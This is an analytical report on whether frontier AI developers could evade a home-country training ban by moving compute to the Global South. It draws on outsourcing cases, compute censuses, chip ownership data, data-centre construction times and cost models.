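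According to MyJoyOnline, Meta says Sama didn't meet its standards, which Sama denies, and a Kenyan workers' organisation told the BBC that Meta was reacting to staff who had spoken out. *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns over Meta’s evasion*, by the workers' rights group Equidem, calls Meta's departure an escape from accountability after years of court scrutiny.

The smart-glasses story fits the timing of Meta's decision to end the contract much better than the lawsuits do. The lawsuits may have damaged the relationship, but Meta kept its labelling contract for almost four years after Motaung sued. The smart-glasses story had embarrassed Meta in front of its customers, and the sociologist Antonio Casilli told PressAfrik that the workers' statements had broken their confidentiality agreements. A client might drop a contractor over that whatever the country's labour law. It is unclear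 from the reports who labels the footage now.

### Wages or rules

Low wages are a good explanation for why labelling initially goes to the South. GIZ compares contractors in the United States, who earned about $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, with Kenyans who earned less than $2 for similar tasks. Remotasks auctions work globally, and the owner of an outsourcing firm called the result a "race to the bottom" on wages, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. But wages don't explain why work left Kenya when it did, since none of the reports mentions a sudden rise in Kenyan pay.

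There is some direct evidence that rules matter too. In December 2024, President William Ruto said Sama had planned to move to Uganda because Kenyans were giving it trouble, and he promised a law to stop such lawsuits. TIME found that the bill, which 35 workers have challenged, would actually protect the outsourcing firms' clients. The senator who drafted it said the industry had asked for the change. In their petition, the workers say he also confirmed that technology firms had threatened to withdraw their investments, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta denies lobbying for the bill. Both politicians wanted it to pass, so they had a reason to exaggerate the risk of companies leaving.

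A client might care more about lawsuits than about small differences in pay. At $1.50 an hour, 260 moderators working 2,000 hours a year would earn roughly $780,000 in total. Moving the work to a country with half the wages would save less than $400,000 a year. If the moderators suing Meta won 1% of what they ask for, they would receive $16 million.

The two explanations overlap, because weak rules are part of what makes the labour cheap. The short Kenyan contracts save employers money by keeping workers from qualifying for benefits. But strict rules don't always drive work away. One labour organiser told Tech Policy Press that large technology companies follow labour law in countries that take it seriously. Wages probably explain why labelling is in the South, while legal trouble can affect which Southern country gets it. The move to Ghana supports the point about legal trouble, but the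 work that moved was moderation, and the evidence for labelling is weaker.

### Why a training run could not simply follow

In these cases, the contract moved and most of the workers stayed behind. The client only had to find other people with laptops, and nearly every country has them. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need chips and power in the new country. If these were already there and available to rent, a developer might move almost as quickly as Remotasks left Kenya. Otherwise, putting them in place would take longer than the few weeks a contractor needs to recruit labellers.

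The pressure on the companies also differed from that of a Northern ban. If Meta was escaping anything, it was the courts of a Southern host country, which had started to hold it responsible. The cases are therefore better evidence of how a company chooses between possible hosts than of whether a prohibition at home would make it leave.

A host country would also have more leverage over a developer that had built a data centre there than Kenya had over Meta, because Meta could leave without abandoning anything so expensive.

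## Where training-scale compute is and who owns it: the censuses

A quick move depends on chips already running in another country. Those chips are hard to locate because cloud companies keep the number at each site secret. Researchers have estimated it from the chips that cloud companies offer for rent, customs records, satellite images and company accounts.

### Cloud regions in 2023

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), made the first attempt to map the AI chips that cloud companies rent to the public. In October 2023, they checked the websites and customer pages of six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. These companies sell computing by region, a group of connected data centres near a named city. For each region, the researchers noted whether customers could rent Nvidia's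 H100 (then the newest chip for training), the A100 from 2020 or the V100 from 2017.

The paper found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips. The United States, China and 15 other countries had A100s or H100s, which are the most useful for training. The paper calls this group the Compute North. Another 13 countries, including Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Malaysia, had only V100s, which the paper considers better suited to inference (running finished models). It calls this group the Compute South. The rest of the world was a Compute Desert with no such chips to rent. It included the United Arab Emirates (UAE), even though the country had three cloud regions.

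The paper counts Singapore as Northern, which leaves India as the only one of the 15 countries outside the Global North. Under the UN's division, Singapore belongs to the South, and it had two regions with A100s while India had one. Latin America, Africa and the Gulf had none.

This census counts a region with a few dozen A100s the same as one with ten thousand. None of the ten experts interviewed for it, three of them from the cloud companies, would or could give a chip count for any region. They generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of each type, so the real gap was probably wider than the map shows. The census also leaves out Google's own AI chips, private clusters such as Meta's, and government supercomputers. The line between training and inference chips is not sharp, since V100s can also train models, only more slowly.

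The interviews also help to explain the pattern. Cloud companies had put their best training chips near the first large group of AI developers, in the United States. Developers in other countries could usually send their training work there without losing much performance. If this explanation is right, Brazil had no A100s in its cloud regions mainly because nobody needed them there. A ban on training in the United States would change that, so the 2023 map is a poor guide to where companies would put chips afterwards.

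### Counting chips as they cross borders

Epoch AI has since built a census that combines customs records with domestic production figures to estimate how much AI computing capacity each country has acquired. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, rich and poor. Epoch AI published these shares in October 2026 and updated the database in November.

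Customs records can capture chips bound for small or secret data centres, as long as importers declare them. But chips can then be moved on without a proper record. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, so some of the chips that arrived in Malaysia may no longer be there.

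Smuggling also makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in AI chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total.

### Counting sites from satellite images

A large training run needs a large data centre, and a national share does not show whether a country has one large data centre or a hundred small ones. Epoch AI therefore keeps a database of individual sites. Its *Methodology* says its researchers find candidates in news reports, company announcements and earlier databases, then examine satellite images. Rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

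The cooling equipment also shows how much power the chips can use, since nearly all of that power turns into heat. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, and work out each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same capacity.

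They then estimate how many chips that power could run. If they don't know which chips a site contains, they assume it has the type its owner was buying about three months earlier. Finally, they convert the chips to H100-equivalents, using each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some early estimates were much worse. Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and first calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

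Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the database covered 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, at 86 sites. By 3 December, the estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database may therefore miss between about a fifth and 70% of the total.

Epoch AI's census misses more sites in some places than in others. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States. Only three of the 86 were Chinese, and Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the same data, attributes this to what researchers can verify from open sources. According to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026), the 75 sites covered in August were in North America, Europe and Asia. Africa and South America may be missing because they have no large AI sites, or because sites there are harder to document. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, however, which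 makes it a little less likely to have overlooked a large one.

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, needs more than 100 MW, and a building with enough cooling equipment for that is hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only a few megawatts. Epoch AI acknowledges that its database may miss many sites below 100 MW, so it is much better evidence of where the largest runs could take place than of where a 10²⁵ FLOP run could.

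### The latest shares

The table combines the customs census with examples of operating sites and the cloud regions of 2023. The American site is the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. The Norwegian site may not be Europe's largest. Its figure comes from Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data. The Chinese figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

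| Place | Share of AI compute since 2022 | A large operating site (H100-equivalents) | Cloud regions with A100s, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Colossus 2: 1,475,000 | 18 |
| China | about 10% | Horinger: roughly 100,000 | 9, without Hong Kong |
| Europe | part of the remaining 18% | CoreWeave Norway: 51,000 | 10 |
| Gulf states | part of the remaining 18% | Stargate UAE: none running yet | 0 |
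| Singapore and Malaysia | part of the remaining 18% | DayOne Nusajaya: 584,000 | 2, both in Singapore |
| India | part of the remaining 18% | Yotta NM1: about 4,000 (June 2025) | 1 |
| Brazil | part of the remaining 18% | none in Epoch AI's August 2026 list | 0 |
| Africa | part of the remaining 18% | none in Epoch AI's August 2026 list | 0 |

Malaysia has changed the most. In 2023 it had one cloud region with V100 GPUs, and it now has one of the largest AI data centres in the world. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a campus in Johor Bahru with 473 MW of power for its computing equipment. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's *Data Centers* ranked the campus fifth in the world by power, though Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio has since overtaken it.

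About half of Nusajaya's capacity is inferred from an assumed construction schedule. In April 2026, four of the ten buildings still looked slightly unfinished. Epoch AI assumed they would take three months to complete and three more to reach full capacity, so it has counted them as operational since 2 October. Without them, the campus has 282,000 H100-equivalents.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of Malaysia's share. In Globaia's copy of the data, the 86 sites had about 13.9 million H100-equivalents on 1 September. If that was 44% of the world's AI compute, the total was around 32 million. Nusajaya would then hold a little under 2% of the total, or about 1% without the four newest buildings. Malaysia's full share is probably higher, because it has at least one other AI site, at Kempas.

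Indonesia also has a substantial site, which Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates at 84,000 H100-equivalents and 72 MW. Like Nusajaya, it is just across the water from Singapore. Oracle reportedly leases the buildings from DayOne, the company behind the Malaysian campus.

For India, the figure is older and less certain. Takshashila Institution's *Building India’s Data Centres* (2025) lists Yotta's NM1 as the country's largest data centre in June 2025, at 5.845 MW. This presumably means the largest with AI chips, since the report puts India's total data centre capacity at 1.2 GW. At about 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent, the rate for Nusajaya's first two buildings, NM1 could run about 4,000 H100s. India has probably added more capacity since then.

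Counting Singapore and the Gulf as part of the South changes the South's results less than it once did. Saudi Aramco was the only developer from a developing region outside China on Epoch AI's 2025 list of the largest models. But the largest operating sites in the table's Southern rows are now in Malaysia and India, neither of which is especially rich.

### Why some rankings put the UAE second

Voronoi, a website that publishes charts, ranks the UAE second in the world for AI computing in 2025. It puts the United States at 39.6 million H100-equivalents, the UAE at more than 23 million, Saudi Arabia at more than 7 million and South Korea at about 5.1 million.

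These numbers cannot describe chips that existed in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world's total had just passed 15 million H100-equivalents when the explorer came out in early 2026. The ranking also lists only about 188,000 chips for the UAE, so each would have to be as fast as 120 H100s, while one of Nvidia's B300 chips counts as about two and a half.

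The likely explanation is that the ranking includes planned sites. Databases often list both existing and planned sites, so adding up every entry counts buildings that nobody has started. The Federal Reserve (2026), for example, uses Epoch AI data on computing clusters that includes projects planned up to 2030. It puts the planned clusters in a separate chart, which omits China because so little is known about Chinese plans. The chip counts in the Voronoi ranking may be so small because they cover only sites whose developers have disclosed how many chips they have.

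Counting only clusters with confirmed locations gives very different results. *Compute Power by Geography*, a chart from the anonymous website Visuals for Humans, uses 482 such clusters from Epoch AI's data. It places 77.6% of their computing speed in the United States, 10.8% in China and less than 12% everywhere else. The chart is not a very authoritative source, but its results are close to those of the customs census.

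Epoch AI's database includes planned data centres only if they have started construction and have a significant chance of completion. Even with these limits, the total capacity of the 86 sites in Globaia's copy would grow from 13.9 million H100-equivalents in September 2026 to 64 million by January 2030.

Stargate UAE shows how much a country's position can depend on whether planned capacity is counted. As of 23 November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) lists the site's current capacity as zero. It projects 253,000 H100-equivalents by 1 December and about 2 million by the start of 2028. The December estimate relies on a satellite image from November 2025, so newer evidence is needed before those chips can be counted as installed. Ranked by final size, the site would be ahead of every data centre now operating, but a developer who needed chips in November 2026 could not have used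 it.

### Who owns the chips

A developer who wants to rent chips also needs the owner's agreement. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It tracked purchases of chips made by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates.

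This share is so close to the 72% of compute located in the United States only by coincidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that a company may build data centres outside its home country. Oracle's chips in Batam, for example, count towards the hyperscalers' share of compute by ownership but Indonesia's share by location. The ownership data leave out chips smuggled into China. Including them, at the median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, would lower the hyperscalers' share by about three percentage points.

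Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of data centres outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. They looked for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them. They began with an AI search tool, checked the results by hand, and recorded who operated each data centre or provided its cloud services. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

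Few projects publish their chip counts, so the paper uses investment as a rough measure of capacity. The table shows how much difference using investment makes.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
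| From another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies therefore run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for about half of the investment. Among projects whose operator is known, they account for about 75% of the value. Chinese companies run projects in several poorer countries, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh, but their projects outside China add up to only 1% of the investment.

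These percentages are approximate for three reasons. The $360 billion of investment includes planned projects, which is also a problem with the UAE's ranking. The researchers' standard search was for "sovereign compute projects" in a country, so it probably found more government-backed projects than private ones. The paper's figure of about 53% for the share of investment operated by foreign companies also includes Chinese companies in China. Without them, the share is about 49% by the paper's own figures.

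Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the American government might reach through location or ownership. They start with an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States, add 48% of the remainder, and get 76%. The 54% covers large data centres in general, many of which have few AI chips. Epoch AI's shares suggest a higher total for AI, about 82% if American companies run 56% of the 18% outside the United States and China. Whether the government could control those foreign sites is a legal question.

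Not every large site has an American operator, however. In countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, the authors found more than $10 billion of existing or planned projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, though some of these projects may just not have announced one. Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips at Nusajaya, the largest known site in the South. The owner could be an American hyperscaler or a company with no connection to the United States, and the difference would matter a great deal to a developer trying to escape an American ban.

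### What the Southern sites could train

Epoch AI puts an H100's 8-bit peak at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and its 16-bit peak is half that. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier for the B200, one H100-equivalent performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days of 16-bit training. Completing a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in that time takes about 3,250 H100-equivalents, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ takes about 162,000. The table shows how long each site would take if one developer used all of it.

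| Site | H100-equivalents now | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | half a day | 25 days |
| The same, without the four newest buildings | 282,000 | 1 day | 52 days |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | 84,000 | 3.5 days | 174 days |
| Yotta NM1, India (June 2025) | about 4,000 | 73 days | 10 years |
| Stargate UAE | 0 | not yet possible | not yet possible |

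The Malaysian, Indonesian and Indian sites could each complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within three months. Only Nusajaya could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. If the first part of Stargate UAE has the capacity Epoch AI expects, it would complete the larger run in 58 days and become the second Southern site able to do so within three months.

Brazil and Africa are missing because the censuses give no chip count for any site there. In 2023, Brazil and South Africa each had one cloud region with V100s. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP over three months would need about 5 MW of H100s. The 10 MW solar farm at Amazon's South African data centre suggests that power supply alone would not rule out such a run there.

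Some of these results depend on the assumptions. With 20% utilisation, the Yotta site would need nearly five months for the smaller run. Nusajaya would still finish the larger one in 50 days with all its buildings, but would take 104 days without the newest four. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. If this doubled the speed, Oracle Batam could complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 87 days, just inside the limit.

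The connections between buildings matter more. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre whether or not a network joins them. Nusajaya's newer buildings have about 60,000 to 75,000 H100-equivalents each, and even one of the larger ones alone would take more than six months to do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer would need at least three of them, joined by fast connections.

The largest runs are also growing. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would take about four months using all of Nusajaya. When Epoch AI launched its database of sites, it projected in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than four times as many as Nusajaya has.

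Finally, a working data centre presumably has customers already. A developer training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP at Nusajaya would need about 0.6% of its capacity, which might come free when another customer's contract ended. For 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would need 28% of the campus for three months, and the owner would have to turn away other customers on a scale that would be hard to keep secret.

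## How long a new site takes and what it costs: construction records and cost models

When no owner will rent out enough chips, a developer has to build a data centre abroad or pay someone else to. In the hypothetical example of a developer facing a ban, a third year of construction was enough to keep the project at home. Real construction times therefore matter a great deal, and researchers have collected quite a few, mostly from the United States.

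### The steps of a build

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compares building times and costs in ten countries. Most of the times in the table come from it. The five months for fitting out is Epoch AI's default when it has no better evidence.

| Step | Typical or recorded time | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
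| Finding land and planning | companies rarely publish it | before everything else |
| Permits | two weeks for the first gas turbines at one Texas site; far longer elsewhere | partly during construction |
| Grid connection | about three years in Scotland, five or more in the rest of the UK | during construction |
| Large transformers | over two years on average in North America, up to five | during construction |
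| On-site gas power, instead of the grid | one to two years in the US | during construction |
| Cooling, racks and network | about five months | after the roof is on |
| Growth to full capacity | about a year | while the first chips are already running |

When a site can open usually depends on when it can get power. A large data centre can need new transmission lines and transformers, which manufacturers make to order. In India, a typical line between states takes 30 to 36 months, and disputes over land often add years. Many American developers avoid the wait by burning gas on site until the grid connection is ready, but they also have to wait for turbines. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028, although smaller turbines are available sooner.

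Planning may add years to the timelines that Phillips-Robins and colleagues report, because they count only from when a company announces a project or begins construction. They mention that Colt, an American company, took six years to open a 100 MW data centre in Mumbai after buying the land. Yet their estimate for India relies on Colt projects in Mumbai and Chennai that took about three and a half years from announcement or the start of construction. If the two Mumbai examples are the same project, about two and a half years passed between the land purchase and the start of their count.

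Building a large data centre also takes many workers. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 workers in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Most were builders and electricians, whom a host country may already have, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues list power engineers and construction managers among the skilled staff that Gulf projects have to attract.

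The chips normally arrive last. The Abilene site received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by December. If a developer built abroad to escape a ban, satellites could photograph the land clearing, and the home government would then have a year or more to block the chip delivery.

### Measured times

Phillips-Robins and colleagues used Epoch AI's records of 20 large American projects to calculate the time from the start of construction to the first working phase. Projects that relied mainly on on-site power took 13 months on average and those that relied on the grid took 25, though some of these times are forecasts for unfinished sites. The researchers suspected that the records over-represent unusually fast projects and that waits for grid connections would lengthen, so they raised their final estimates to 18 months with on-site power and 30 with the grid.

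It can be hard to tell how long even a finished site took to build. The same paper gives 13 months for Abilene's first phase and later gives Epoch AI's estimate of 16 months. Companies disagree about whether a site is "operational" when it first draws power or when its chips start working.

The best Southern record is from Malaysia. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing at DayOne's Nusajaya campus to June 2023. The first two buildings, with 50 MW, were fully working by the end of December 2024, so they took no more than 19 months. The campus reached 240 MW by January 2026, after 31 months, and probably 473 MW by October. That pace is slower than at the quickest American sites, but 19 months is only one month more than the Carnegie estimate for an American site with its own power.

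### The fastest build

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set the record with Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. By the company's account, the first system took about 122 days, and doubling it to around 200,000 chips took about 92 more, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* reports.

xAI managed this mainly by avoiding the slow steps. According to R&D World, it turned down quotes of 18 to 24 months for a new building and took over an abandoned Electrolux factory. The factory initially had only 15 MW of power, so xAI leased generators, along with a quarter of all the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. City officials approved the project in what Fortune (2024) called "extreme haste", although the local utility expected it to need up to 150 MW and a million gallons of water a day. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that xAI ran gas turbines before it had formal air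 permits, and they don't consider the project representative.

A developer trying to repeat this in the South could easily find an empty factory, and a government that wanted the project might be even more accommodating than Memphis. But few countries are likely to have that much cooling equipment available to lease, so the developer would have to import it along with the generators. The developer might also need an export licence for its chips, which xAI did not.

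According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, xAI took six months to reach 200 MW at Colossus 2, its second Memphis site, while similar projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took about 15. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* also reports this comparison. After people in Tennessee objected to gas turbines, xAI put them across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators gave temporary approval. This looks like regulatory arbitrage, though xAI only had to go to a neighbouring state.

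### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also built a financial model of a 100 MW data centre to find out what makes a country attractive to investors. For each of ten countries (Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States), they estimated the cost of building and running the site, its taxes and its opening date. They assumed that a large technology company pays for the site, rents out each chip for about $10 an hour at first, keeps 70% of the chips busy and replaces them every four years. They then added twelve years of profits to a resale value, discounting both at about 6% a year.

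An American site is worth roughly $10 billion on these assumptions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated how much various problems would reduce that value, as shown in the table.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, partly passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
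| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

The UAE ranks first, with a site worth 3.5% more than one in the United States, which ranks second. Finland, Canada and India follow, and Germany is last. The order largely follows construction speed. The estimated time to first operation is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

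An Indian site is worth at most about 5.5% less than an American one, because a one-year delay would remove about 5.5% of the American site's value and put the United States behind India. India also offers foreign data centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday if they serve customers around the world, which could close much of that gap. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the holiday could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a site of this size. If these numbers are roughly right, a company that could no longer use its site at home would lose little by building in India instead.

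The model also gives a small cost of delay for a developer, because it treats the data centre as a property to rent out. At a 6% discount rate, receiving $10 billion a year later costs about $570 million, which is close to the model's estimate of $543 million. The estimate is therefore mostly the ordinary cost of being paid later. According to the paper, opening early also helps a developer train better models and win customers, but rental prices don't capture these benefits.

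In the invented example, the project lost 30% of its value with each year of delay, so the three-year build was worth 27 after discounting. At 5.5% a year, it would be worth about 68. The developer needs 35 to make leaving worthwhile under a ban, so the lower rate would change its decision from staying to leaving. A three-year wait could therefore deter a company racing to build the best model from moving, while barely discouraging one that only wanted to own a data centre.

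The model leaves out several things that matter more under a ban. Its costs include tariffs but not the chance that a government refuses an export licence. It also assumes the same revenue in every country. The 6% rate suits companies such as Microsoft, which can borrow cheaply, but a small developer moving abroad to escape a ban would surely pay more. India and the UAE are the only Global South countries in the model, so the ranking cannot show how Malaysia or Brazil would do. The paper reports only moderate-to-low confidence in its timelines outside the United States, which are based partly on judgement.

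### War in the Gulf

The model's main result for the UAE does not account for a war that has made the country less attractive. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

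Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how war could affect the value of a UAE site. In their short-war scenario, projects open six months late, construction, excluding computing equipment, costs 10% more, and insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year. A UAE site would then be worth 1.7% less than an American one. In a long war, the delay, extra cost and insurance rate would double, the UAE site would be worth 7.8% less, and the UAE would fall to sixth place.

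Even the second scenario may be too optimistic about insurance. The paper assumes that insurance costs 1% of the investment, but it cites an estimate that $100 million of war cover in the Gulf now costs $5 million, or 5%. An owner might insure only part of the site, though, which would narrow the gap.

El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* quotes an executive at a state-owned AI company as saying that work on Stargate UAE "never stopped", and reports that the first 200 MW was almost finished. But six people told Reuters that the government was revising its plan for the larger 5 GW campus, of which Stargate is the first part. The government will probably spread the data centres around the country and may put some underground. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned.

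Spreading the sites out would protect them, but it could make the campus less useful for very large training runs, which need fast connections between chips. The distance would matter less for a run the size of Grok 4's, since the first 200 MW should be enough.

### What countries have announced and what they have built

According to Epoch AI, none of the UAE's planned 5 GW of data centre capacity is running yet. Builders began clearing land for Stargate in June 2025, and the first 200 MW is projected to open on 1 December 2026, about 18 months later. A similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman was more than a year late.

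Reaching Stargate's full 1 GW would take eight more 100 MW buildings, and the latest satellite image showed no clear sign of them. Chip supply could also limit the project, since reported export agreements suggest that it can buy about 100,000 advanced chips a year. The Times of Israel cites an estimate that 200 MW can power roughly that many. At the same power per chip, 1 GW would need about 500,000 chips, or five years' supply.

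At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to as much as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 1,900 in India. A 100 MW site running all year uses about 0.9 terawatt-hours, so the Gulf's supply is large enough for many sites of that size.

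Malaysia has built more than the UAE with less publicity, but it may struggle to keep building as quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that the national water commission had warned the country could face widespread water shortages within five years, even without the extra demand from data centres. Fortune also noted that cooling takes far more energy there than in northern countries. In the Carnegie model, heat adds little to an investor's costs, so water and power supplies are more likely to limit construction.

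India has the widest gap between plans and evidence of working AI sites. Amazon and Microsoft each announced more than a gigawatt of data centres there, but the largest Indian AI site in the mid-2025 count drew under 6 MW. Colt's 100 MW in Mumbai shows that a company can build at a useful scale in India, but not whether the building contains AI chips. Brazil's government proposed a tax programme called REDATA in September 2025, and politicians were still debating it almost a year later, according to The New Republic. The programme would reward data centres that use clean energy and reserve 10% of their computing capacity for the domestic market. A developer moving to Brazil to train a very large model might dislike the second condition, but it could still use the other 90% of the capacity.

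### Whether opposition at home already pushes projects south

Some US state and local governments have begun restricting data centres themselves, which is a weak test of what a wider building ban would do. In July 2026, New York's governor signed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres. On 3 August, the governor of Texas announced a moratorium that would last until the state's energy regulators had audited every data centre, The New Republic reports. Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site, has banned future data centres, according to Epoch AI.

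These restrictions could change the Carnegie ranking, published in June. Carnegie attributed America's speed largely to states like Texas, where developers could avoid the opposition they faced elsewhere. If restrictions delayed a typical American project by a year, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. But two of those four countries are in the North, and a developer could try one of the other 48 states before going abroad.

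The New Republic argues that companies are already escaping public anger by building in Latin America. Data centre capacity in Mexico grew by 142% between 2024 and 2026, and CloudHQ announced a $4.8 billion campus in Querétaro in September 2025. Google announced a data centre worth about $850 million in Uruguay in 2024. Forecasters expect Brazil's hyperscale market to double between 2025 and 2030, to $6.46 billion.

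This is weak evidence of displacement. Google and CloudHQ made their announcements before the state moratoria, and nearly all of Mexico's growth probably came before them too. Local opposition in the United States may have started earlier, but cheap land, renewable power and growing local demand would explain the same investments. The New Republic itself lists the first two among the region's attractions.

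The projects are also small by the standards of AI training. At Nusajaya's cost of about $38 million per megawatt, including chips, Google's $850 million would buy a little over 20 MW. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the largest American technology companies will spend $670 billion on computing in 2026. Brazil's whole hyperscale market in 2030 would be about 1% of that. The reports don't specify how much of the new capacity is for AI, or for training in particular.

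Local opposition could also add months or years to a project in the Global South, as it does in the United States. In Querétaro, residents blame data centres for blackouts and water restrictions, although old infrastructure may be partly responsible. Indigenous leaders in Chile opposed a Google facility in 2024, and others in the Brazilian state of Ceará say nobody consulted them before construction began on their land. The New Republic argues that governments competing for investment will be reluctant to challenge the companies, which might help developers build quickly.

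### One run, with and without a site

Suppose that a developer wants to do a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, on a 100 MW site. The Times of Israel's figures imply about 1.9 kW for each chip in Nvidia's GB300 servers, and Abilene uses roughly 2 kW for each of its GB200s. At 2 kW, the site holds 50,000 chips. If each does the 7.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day calculated earlier for a B200:

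5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 7.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 128 days

Building the site would take 18 to 24 months, four to six times as long as the training run. The table compares this with other ways to get the chips.

| Starting point | Wait for chips | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent 50,000 chips at a working site | none, if the owner agrees | 4 months | 4 months |
| Convert a factory as fast as xAI did | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
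| Build a new site, with all chips ready on opening day | 18–24 months | 4 months | 22–28 months |
| Build a new site and add chips steadily over a year | 18–24 months | 10 months | 28–34 months |

The last row is based on the Carnegie assumption that a new site takes a year to reach full capacity. It is also based on the assumption that the developer can start training on the first chips and add the others as they arrive. If the chips ran at 20% of their peak speed instead of 40%, training on a full site would take more than eight months, and construction would take only two to three times as long as the run.

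Renting is cheaper as well as faster. The run needs about 6.4 million chip-days, which would cost roughly $1.5 billion at Carnegie's starting price of $10 per chip per hour. Building the site would cost about $3.8 billion at Nusajaya's prices, but the builder would keep it afterwards and could rent it out or train more models there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research finding that about 80% of such an investment goes on computing equipment. If the host government changed its mind, the developer might still be able to take that equipment elsewhere, leaving behind buildings and power equipment worth roughly $760 million.

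The Carnegie construction timelines don't apply to smaller training runs. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only a couple of megawatts, and a developer could probably find an existing building with that much power.

How far a developer doing the largest training runs falls behind while building a new site depends partly on whether competitors obey the ban. If they keep training and the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the biggest will be 25 times larger after two years, and a developer that spent that time building will be far behind. If the ban stops everyone else, that developer could still have one of the largest training runs in the world when its site opens.

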